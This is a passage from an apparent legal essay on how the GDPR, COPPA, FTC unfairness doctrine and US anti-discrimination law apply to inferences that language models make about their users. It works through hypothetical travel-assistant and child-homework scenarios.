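The authorities then changed their position. The Article 29 Working Party's draft *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) stated that classifying people by age, sex or height could be profiling "regardless of any predictive purpose". The final version (2018), known as WP251, came out four months later without those words. Under it, whether such a classification is profiling depends on its purpose, and a business that sorts its customers by age only to get an overview of them is not profiling. Both versions list three elements of profiling: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its objective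 is to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

WP251 is still the main guidance on the definition. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed it. So although lawmakers took "intended" out of the definition, the guidance still contains something very like it.

### A purposive and a functional reading

On a purposive reading, profiling requires someone to process data in order to evaluate a person. The travel company in version 2 wants to sell flights, and nobody there set out to assess the customer's income, so the company is not profiling her even if the model guesses her income accurately.

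Under a functional reading, whether processing counts as profiling depends on what it does. A system that infers a trait from someone's data and then acts on it is evaluating that person, even if nobody planned the evaluation. Privacy International's *Data Is Power* leans toward this reading when it describes profiling as processing that serves to "derive, infer, predict or evaluate" information about people.

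The Working Party's customer statistics example doesn't help the travel company much. Those statistics lead to no conclusion about any individual customer, whereas the model draws one about this woman and changes her offers. It also doesn't matter that evaluating her is only a step towards something else. A bank scores loan applicants because it wants to lend profitably, and nobody doubts that it profiles them. Unlike the travel company, however, the bank chose to score people.

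The functional reading covers almost every conversation with a chatbot, including one that explains gravity more simply to a user who writes like a child. That breadth would be absurd if profiling were forbidden, but the GDPR permits profiling where the company has a legal ground and follows the general principles. The functional reading is therefore the better one for version 2, though the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question for language models. It works less well for version 3, because the Working Party takes "evaluating" to suggest "some form of assessment or judgement", and a representation that changes nothing is hardly a judgement.

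The GDPR's general principles apply to all personal data, so the label "profiling" has a limited effect under that law, though it does strengthen the right to object. The label can matter a great deal under the AI Act, which uses the GDPR's definition. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format can normally avoid the Act's high-risk classification because its task is narrow. On a functional reading of profiling, the software could lose that exemption because the underlying language model assessed the applicants while reformatting their CVs.

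### Whether an activation is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The customer's messages clearly qualify if she has an account. The activations the model computes from them are a harder case because they are unlabelled numbers that exist only briefly.

In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish exam candidate wanted to see his marked script. The Court of Justice held that information, including opinions such as the examiner's comments, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. In version 2, the inference about the customer's income affects which flights she sees, so it relates to her through its effect, even though it has no purpose. In version 3, only its content could link it to her, since a probe could read her income from the activations.

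The GDPR sets no minimum duration for processing, and its definition covers using data as well as storing them, so it doesn't help a company much to reply that the activations exist only for a fraction of a second. The company has a stronger argument from *YS* (2014), in which the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. It could argue that activations are the model's analysis. *Nowak* makes this harder because it treated an examiner's comments, which are also analysis, as personal data. The Working Party also describes derived or inferred data as "new" personal data.

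Draft guidelines on language models from the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the EU, support the wider view. According to the draft, as quoted in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), processing may still take place "within intermediate operations" even if neither the input nor the output contains personal data. The Council of Europe was due to consider the guidelines for adoption in November 2026. It intends them as practical guidance on its own data protection treaty, so they don't bind anyone who interprets the GDPR.

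The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, deals with the opposite question of when data are anonymous. Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026), a law firm's guide to it, explains that an inference counts against anonymity if it meets three conditions:

- It relates to a single identified or identifiable person.
- It could affect that person's rights and interests.
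- It relies on that person's actual data rather than on general knowledge.

The inference about the traveller meets the first condition and probably the third, though it combines what she wrote about night shifts with a general association between night work and low pay. The second condition separates version 2, where she loses a flight, from version 3, where a company could say the inference affects nothing.

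The answer can also differ between companies. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court held that data without names may be personal data for a body that can identify the people concerned, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of doing so. The EDPB's draft takes account of this judgment, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The travel company knows who its customer is, but a data centre that processes unlabelled numbers for it may not, so the same numbers could be personal data for the company and not for the data centre.

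The EDPB's best-known work on language models, its opinion of December 2024, mostly concerns questions other than profiling. Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* reports that the opinion covers when a trained model counts as anonymous, when companies can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if the training was unlawful. Anonymity here is about whether someone could extract personal data in the *training* text from the model. A model that is anonymous in that sense could still infer a great deal about its current user.

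Some lawyers think the concept of personal data is already far too broad. Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection was turning into a "law of everything". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) uses her phrase to criticise the authorities' interpretations. Counting each short-lived list of numbers as personal data would strengthen that complaint, particularly if users gained nothing from it.

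### Sensitive traits that nobody asked for

Article 9 gives stricter protection to certain data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Companies need a special justification to process these data, such as the person's explicit consent. Income, age, gender and education are not on the list. The guess that loses the traveller her direct flight is therefore not sensitive data. Guessing her religion from a request for a kosher meal would produce sensitive data, even if the guess had no effect on her trip.

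Two judgments of the Court of Justice make Article 9 well suited to emergent user models. The first, C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an authority published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the declaration never mentions it. The Court held that Article 9 covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait.

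The second, C-252/21 (2023), concerned Meta's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, such as dating sites. The Court held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore cannot defend an emergent user model under Article 9 by arguing that nobody wanted the inference or that it is often wrong.

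The Court added in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the customer may have been buying for someone else, so data can count as health data when the inference about the customer's health is only probable.

All three cases, however, concerned data that a person or a program could read, such as names, visits and orders. Whether an activation "reveals" anything if nobody decodes it is an open question. The question is easier when the inference shows up in the model's response. In an experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama wrote a story about K-pop for a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things, so a reader could see the assumption about the user's ethnicity.

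Applied literally, these judgments would turn most long conversations into sensitive data. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2024 that this makes the category unworkable, since nearly any data can reveal something sensitive once inferences are easy to make, and that laws should regulate harm and risk instead. Companies would also struggle to get explicit consent for inferences they don't know about. A chatbot could ask every user at the start to consent to anything it might infer, but consent that vague would hardly be specific enough to be valid.

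### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 protects people against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it. None of these conditions refers to intent. Article 22 also covers decisions made without profiling, so the dispute about the definition of profiling doesn't matter here.

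The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) widened the meaning of "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold it to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that the score itself was an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal of a loan had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain much, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

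SCHUFA deliberately produced a score and passed it to another company, so the case is an imperfect precedent for calling a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's income a decision, even if the rest of the system draws strongly on that estimate. It is simpler to look at what the chatbot ends up doing, such as refusing payment by instalments or leaving out an insurance policy.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, note that showing someone specific content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences. A travel assistant that picks three flights out of forty does much the same job as a recommender system. The user still chooses among the three, but her choice is not the human involvement that would take the case outside Article 22. The Working Party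 explains that such involvement must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The main obstacle is that the effect on her must be significant. A worse connection to Honolulu is unlikely to affect her as much as a refused loan would. But the threshold isn't always high. The 2025 Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

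### Purpose, accuracy and access when nobody kept a record

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the principle of *purpose limitation* requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. This is of little help against an emergent user model, because the principle restricts new purposes and an unintended inference has no purpose of its own. The company collected the messages to find flights, and the model inferred the user's income while doing so. The principle of *data minimisation*, which limits processing to what the purpose requires, seems more promising, since finding a flight doesn't require an estimate of the customer's income. But the company can't easily stop the model from inferring something when it processes a mention of night shifts.

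The *accuracy* principle requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Emergent user models are often inaccurate, but it isn't clear what correcting one would mean. A user could tell the chatbot the truth, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped hints sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. Holmov and colleagues found that editing the model's representation of one trait tends to change its other assumptions too.

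Article 15 gives people a right of access, which includes a copy of their data. By the time a request arrives, the activations are gone. The company would send the traveller a transcript of her conversation, which she already has, and could truthfully add that it holds no information about her income. The company doesn't have to keep activations in case someone requests access, since the GDPR's preamble discourages retaining data solely for that purpose.

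Asking the chatbot doesn't work either, because a model's answers rarely include its assumptions about the user. The company could answer the request by running a probe on the conversation to check for accidental profiling, but it would then be evaluating the customer's income on purpose, which is itself profiling.

For automated decisions, Article 15 also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this, but that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this explanation without reading any activations, by running the conversation again without the remark about night shifts and checking whether the direct flight appears. However, this right covers only decisions significant enough for Article 22, so the traveller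 probably couldn't insist on it for her flight.

### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), written before chatbots became popular, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from that data. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. In their view, the Court's judgments in *YS* and *Nowak* left the quality of a company's reasoning largely outside data protection law.

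They proposed a new right against high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade people's privacy or damage their reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question
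3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, people could challenge inferences that they consider unreasonable.

Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) disagree in part, arguing that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions, so people can contest an opinion about them as incorrect without any new right. If they are correct, the law needs better enforcement more than another right. Companies would also object that explaining their inferences exposes trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge.

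Emergent user models pose a more basic difficulty for the proposal, which requires the company to justify an inference before drawing it. A company can't do that for an inference it never decided to draw. One could instead ask companies to justify the inferences their systems foreseeably make, perhaps after testing for them. The travel company would then have no good answer for why night shifts are an acceptable basis for hiding a direct flight. But hiding a flight may not be an important decision in Wachter and Mittelstadt's sense, in which case their right wouldn't cover it.

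### What changes with memory and advertising

Many of these difficulties disappear once the software writes an inference down. If the assistant saves "prefers cheap flights, probably low income" in a memory file, the note is personal data by any test. The user can demand a copy, correct it or have it erased. The purposive reading of profiling is also much easier to satisfy, because companies build memory features to keep and use information about their users. A company could still argue that it meant to store only what users mention, but the software would use the guess to evaluate the user from then on.

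Regulators already treat storing an inference as a separate step that needs its own justification. In its guidelines on platforms, the EDPB accepts that a duty to protect children can justify estimating users' ages, but advises platforms not to store the estimated age or age range permanently on that basis alone. The Council of Europe's draft lists memory features that keep conversations indefinitely among the risks of chatbots, according to Rijo.

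Storage also makes mistakes last longer. A wrong guess that might have lost the user one flight could affect her offers for years if it is saved as a note. The EU's data protection law for the police requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. The GDPR has no such rule, though labelling guesses as guesses would be a sensible way to comply with its accuracy principle.

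Advertising adds a new purpose. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements, at first outside the EU. A year later, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), drew attention to the privacy risks of personalised advertising in chatbots. A company that selects advertisements by what its chatbot has inferred about users is profiling them on either reading, and several rules become much stricter:

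- Users can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.
- In C-252/21, the Court held that Meta's interest in personalised advertising did not outweigh the interests of users who had not consented.
- The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertisements on online platforms that rely on profiling with sensitive data. The EDPB stresses that this ban applies even where the GDPR would have allowed the processing.

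The last rule may not cover private conversations with a chatbot, since the Act defines platforms as services that spread users' information to the public.

Most targeted advertising doesn't affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but the Working Party makes an exception for some advertising that exploits people's weaknesses. Its example is someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for expensive loans and may go further into debt.

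### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a separate package from the one that changed the AI Act. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that cannot identify the person it relates to. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this change in February 2026.

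The member states agreed on their position on October 21, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Earlier in the year, their first compromise text had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed dropping these changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

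The dispute is over a new article on legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian campaign group noyb, objects that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including both the training and the use of AI products. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it more cautiously, saying that the legal ground would remain the GDPR's existing Article 6 and that people could still object. An earlier note from the Council of the EU confirms that the Commission's version covered the "development and operation" of AI systems and included a new exception for sensitive data.

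If "operation" stays in the final text, a company will find it easier to justify what its chatbot infers while talking to people. The rules on access, accuracy and automated decisions would still apply. The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament does not expect to agree on its position until February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

Regulators have concentrated on training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) that several technology companies had promised not to train AI models on private e-mails and messages. The Commission is still examining other questions about AI agents and personalised tools. The statement does not settle questions about what a model infers about a user during a conversation.

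### The travel assistant under the GDPR

The table is for a traveller who has an account and lives in the EU. Its last column covers an assistant that saves its guess about her income.

| | Version 1: income classifier | Version 2: unprompted inference | Version 3: inference with no effect | Version 2 with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GDPR covers her messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The inference is personal data | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Yes |
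| Profiling, purposive reading | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Profiling, functional reading | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sensitive data | No | No | No | No |
| Article 22 covers the choice of flights | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| She can get a copy of the inference | Yes | No, nobody recorded it | No, nobody recorded it | Yes |

In version 1, the company must tell her that it estimates customers' incomes and must have a legal ground for doing so. If she asks for her data, she will see the estimate, and she can contest it.

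In version 2, her best argument may be the Article 5 principle that companies must process data fairly. It doesn't depend on the definition of profiling, and she doesn't need a record of the inference if she can show that other customers got better answers to the same request. That evidence is hard to get because she sees only her own conversation. If the assistant also decides whether she may pay in instalments, Article 22 probably applies, and she can ask for an explanation and, in most cases, a human review.

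Unlike the AI Act's bans, the GDPR also covers version 3, but it gives her little protection there. The company needs a legal ground for processing her messages, and it has one because she asked it to find her a flight.

If the assistant has memory, its guess can affect her well beyond the trip. Suppose it saves the guess in June and she starts a better-paid job in September. In December, the company still holds the outdated guess, so the assistant leaves out the direct flights and shows her an advertisement for a holiday loan at 19% interest. Under the GDPR, she can have the guess corrected and the advertising stopped, provided she finds out that the guess was saved.

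## Do rules about knowledge, unfairness or discrimination fit better?

A law can base liability on what a company knew about a user, whether its conduct was unfair, or whether it treated some groups worse than others, instead of on the company's intent or how it handles personal data. United States law uses all of these approaches, but they differ greatly in how well they cover a guess that exists only in a model's activations.

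### A ten-year-old and her homework

Suppose a ten-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with fractions. She mentions recess and her teacher's sticker chart but not her age, and the chatbot switches to shorter sentences and uses pizza slices as examples. Its activations encode that she is a child, which a probe would detect, but nobody at the company has run one.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law from 1998, requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It covers all services directed to children, but a general service, such as most chatbots, is covered only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information.

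Congress deliberately narrowed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Early drafts applied to operators that "knowingly" collected personal information from children, a word that in federal case law includes what someone ought to have known. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, cited this history in a proposal to amend its rule when it refused to cover operators that merely have reason to know (FTC, 2024).

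According to the FTC's guide for companies, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, an operator has actual knowledge if it asks for and receives information that reveals a user's age, such as a birth year or school grade. General services don't have to investigate how old their users are. But "otherwise collecting" information that establishes that a visitor is under 13 also triggers the law, so there is a good argument that the law applies when a girl types "I'm ten". Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay (2024) asked the FTC to confirm that what a child types into a chatbot can give its operator actual knowledge.

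No employee has to read the information for a company to count as knowing it. In 2014, Yelp paid $450,000 to settle FTC charges that its app had registered several thousand children who entered their real birth dates, which Yelp blamed on a bug. But the girl with the fractions never gave her age, and the company running the model has no record of it that anyone could look up.

### What a company knows

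Courts normally attribute to a company what its employees and other agents know about matters relevant to their work. Some courts also let a jury add together what different employees know. The court did so in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report it. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in fraud cases.

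Adding up employees' knowledge doesn't show that the company knows about the girl when none of them knows anything about her. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents whose knowledge counts as the company's.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's highest court had to decide whether the seller knew of the buyers' mistake. The majority examined what the programmer had known. That made sense because the software followed fixed instructions that he had written, whereas the engineers who trained a chatbot wrote no instruction about recess and sticker charts.

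A court could instead treat activations as company records, like Yelp's birth dates, although a company can't interpret activations just by looking them up. It first has to train a probe. What activations represent about the user is also often wrong. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, Llama and Gemma increasingly represented the user as a child. If every such representation counted as knowledge, the law would treat companies as knowing that many of their adult customers were children.

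Activations alone therefore probably don't give a company actual knowledge. The case for actual knowledge is stronger if the model's written reasoning includes "the user seems to be about ten" and the company keeps it. Anyone can read that sentence, and a simple text search would find it, though it can also be wrong.

### Wilful blindness

A company can't escape by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as knowing about the patent. It set two conditions for wilful blindness:

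1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate action to avoid learning it.

The Court held that ignoring a known risk is not enough. The FTC relies on this judgment when it states that COPPA's actual knowledge standard already includes wilful disregard of the fact that "a particular user is a child".

A provider that has never trained an age probe would rarely meet either condition for one particular girl. It would be more likely to meet them if its safety team flagged her account as probably a child's and a manager told the team to delete the flag and stop checking. A provider that has read the research, expects that many children use its chatbot and decides not to check falls between these cases, and is probably safe under *Global-Tech*.

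### Age prediction by design

Some companies now estimate age deliberately. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT to identify users who are probably under 18 and give them extra protection. The system uses signals such as how old an account is and when the person is usually active. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age.

The output of such a system is much closer to knowledge, because someone chose the question, tested the answers and connected the result to the product. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, issued in February 2026, says that a general-audience service has actual knowledge if its age check identifies a user as 11 years old. The statement counts tools that infer a likely age from various signals as age verification.

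Two companies may hold equally good evidence of the same girl's age, but only the one that built an age predictor is likely to have legal duties towards her. To soften this result, the FTC won't take action against general services that collect data to determine children's ages without parental consent, provided they use the data only for that purpose, delete it promptly and take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. But COPPA applies in full once a check has identified a child.

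### "Reasonable certainty" in the EU

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing users advertisements based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor (under 18). Under Article 28(3), platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. These rules probably don't cover private chats with a standalone chatbot, but they may cover a chatbot inside a social network.

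Reasonable certainty is hard to reach by prediction. Suppose 5% of a service's users are minors, and its predictor flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. The chance that a flagged user is a minor is then

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

The company could make the predictor stricter, so that it flags only 0.1% of adults but also only 40% of minors. About 95% of flagged users would then be minors, which sounds reasonably certain, but the company would miss three minors in five.

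Running a probe on existing activations would be additional processing, so Article 28(3) seems not to require it. But Article 28(1) still requires platforms accessible to minors to protect them with appropriate measures. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), a platform can't escape this duty just by banning minors in its terms. It should be aware that it has young users if, for example, it is known to appeal to them or independent research has found them there. A platform that knows it has young users must protect them even if it hasn't worked out which users are minors.

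### Companion chatbots

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven US states that had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. These chatbots simulate a friend or partner, so a user's age and mood matter a great deal.

California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that the operator must tell these users that they are talking to a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours. California's law does not include the stronger rules on manipulation that Washington and Oregon adopted. Their laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

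Washington's duties apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, operators must then take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. This wording focuses on the techniques' effects, so it suits a habit that emerged from training. But the duties protect a teenager on a general companion app only if the operator knows she is a minor.

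New York's law avoids that problem by requiring operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The law has been in force since November 5, 2025, and doesn't depend on a user's age. Because it requires operators to look for these signs, they can't defend themselves by saying that they never looked.

In June 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which combines several bills on children's safety. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that most of its main parts, including the chatbot rules, would apply if a company knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor. A court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. Another part, the Stop Profiling Youth and Kids Act, uses the narrower test of actual knowledge or wilful disregard,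 so it would be harder to enforce against emergent user models. A Senate committee advanced its own Kids Online Safety Act in August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). Neither bill was law at that point.

| Standard | What someone must prove | Example | Is an unread inference enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company knew that this user was a child | COPPA | Probably not |
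| Wilful disregard | It thought this highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out | COPPA, as the FTC interprets it | Only if the company avoided reading it |
| Reasonable certainty | It was aware, with little room for doubt | Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) | Probably not |
| Should have known | A reasonably diligent company would have found out | Chatbot rules in the KIDS Act | Possibly |

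### Whether these rules reward not looking

Rules about knowledge, unfairness or discrimination often fit better. In comments to the FTC, several state attorneys general argued that platforms would rather not know which of their videos are aimed at children, because not knowing lets them collect data from everyone for targeted advertising. Another group called this incentive "perverse". In IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, privacy expert Dawson calls the problem the "actual knowledge" paradox and hopes the FTC's new policy will begin to resolve it.

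Wilful disregard is only a partial remedy. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected that an earlier version of the KIDS Act relied throughout on this standard, which it called extremely high. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* reports that other critics also found it too weak.

The usual argument for an actual-knowledge standard is that it protects privacy. Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* warns that a broader standard reduces privacy for users of all ages. Industry groups told the FTC that companies would collect more data to work out which users were children, or treat every user as a child.

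That argument is weaker for chatbots, since a language model may already have inferred the girl's age from messages it had to read anyway. But reading out that inference would still turn a temporary representation into a label on her account, and the company would have to label every adult too. New York's approach seems better where it is feasible, because a company can check its chatbot for dangerous answers without labelling anyone's age. Parental consent can't work that way, because the company must decide that a user is a child before it can ask a parent.

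### Inferences in American privacy law

Even a company that knows a user is a child may not have to treat every inference about her as personal information. Consumer advocates wanted COPPA to cover inferences about children, and industry groups wanted the FTC to exclude them. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which companies had to follow from April 2026, excludes inferences drawn from sources other than the child. It leaves less clear whether inferences from the child's own messages, the kind a chatbot makes, are covered.

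California's general privacy law covers inferences if a company draws them from personal information "to create a profile about a consumer". In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even if the company generated them internally. But a company does not create a profile, in his example, if it works out a customer's full postal code for a delivery and then deletes it. A company whose travel assistant guesses a customer's income, picks three flights and keeps no record of her could make the same argument, but not if the assistant saves the guess.

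Virginia's privacy law defines profiling as automated processing "to evaluate, analyze, or predict" personal aspects of someone, so it leaves the same doubt about purpose as the EU definition. Virginians can opt out only of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. An assistant's choice of which flights to recommend is unlikely to qualify.

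### Unfairness without intent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the statute, the FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC's test for unfairness doesn't mention intent or knowledge. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a pest control company had raised the fees of more than 200,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed price. Each customer lost little, but together they paid over $7 million too much. The court upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness and rejected the company's defence that it had relied on its lawyers' advice.

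The FTC has also applied the test to AI. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, but didn't claim that anyone there wanted these results. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

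In version 2 of the travel example, where the assistant leaves out the direct flight unprompted, one woman's nine hours in an airport might not be a substantial injury. But the FTC can add up small harms to many people, which the European Commission's reading of the AI Act doesn't allow. If the assistant does this to 50,000 customers and each loses time and convenience worth $40, the total injury is $2 million.

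The travel company would reply that she could have checked another website. American courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and the means to avoid it. She had the means, but she had no reason to suspect that an assistant that promised to find her flights had left out the best one for her. The company could also point to the benefits of tailoring, but the assistant could have listed the cheap fares first and still shown the direct flight.

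The test has the same result in version 1, where the company built an income classifier, because she suffers the same injury. In version 3, where the inference changes nothing, she suffers no injury, so there is no violation. If the assistant tells her that no direct flight exists, the FTC could call this deception, which doesn't require intent either.

The Department of Transportation has its own power over airlines and travel agents that sell flights. Its 2020 rule defines unfairness by the same three conditions and explicitly requires no proof of intent. Unfairness therefore fits the missing flight better than the other American rules do.

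Enforcement is weaker than the rule. She can't sue under the FTC Act herself, though many states have similar laws that allow private lawsuits. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) took away the FTC's quickest route through the courts to get people's money back. The agency has also become more cautious about AI. In December 2025, it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because it decided the original complaint hadn't met the legal requirements.

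### Disparate treatment by a model

American discrimination law protects only certain traits, and a low income isn't normally one of them. So the woman has no claim about the flight unless the omission is connected to a protected trait such as her race. But she also asked to pay in instalments, which is a form of credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other traits.

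Suppose an assistant decides which customers may pay in instalments. It infers from one customer's surname that she is Black and refuses her, though it would have accepted a white customer with the same finances. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's work on surnames makes the inference plausible, though they did not test lending.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It requires intent, but not hostility. In *Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles water department made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The department wasn't prejudiced and its statistics were correct, but the Supreme Court still found discrimination because the department used each woman's sex to set her payments.

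*Manhart* is the best precedent for holding the travel company liable. The assistant used her race, and she would have received the instalments if her race had been different. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court applied much the same test to employees, asking whether changing the person's sex would have changed the employer's decision.

However, the water department had chosen to use sex, while nobody at the travel company chose to use race. In *Feeney* (1979), which concerned a preference for veterans in state jobs, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires the state to have chosen a policy "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, suggests how a court might react. In 2024, a federal judge refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers when deciding whether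 Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. But she dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and let the claim about unequal results continue.

A court would therefore probably not find disparate treatment if the company did not know what its assistant was doing. That changes if an employee discovers that the model relies on race and the company keeps using the model, because the company has then chosen to continue using race, as the water department chose to use sex.

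She would also have to prove that the model acted on her race and not on something associated with it, such as the conversation topics that affected salary advice in Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests. If the assistant refuses instalments to everyone who talks about budgets, it hasn't used anyone's race, even if Black customers are more likely to talk about budgets.

### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

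*Disparate impact* covers that second case. It means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Supreme Court held that good intentions were no defence. A case under this doctrine usually has three steps:

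1. The person who sues shows that a particular practice causes the unequal results.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The person can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm.

In employment cases, federal guidelines treat it as a warning sign when a group's success rate is less than four fifths of the best group's rate. An assistant that approved 60% of white customers and 45% of Black customers would fail that test, because 45/60 is 75%, which is less than four fifths. Applying the test doesn't require knowing whether the model had inferred race, budgets or anything else, so disparate impact fits emergent user models very well.

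The US federal government has largely stopped using disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* describes. In February 2026, the housing department proposed dropping its own rule and leaving the question to the courts, according to Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders*.

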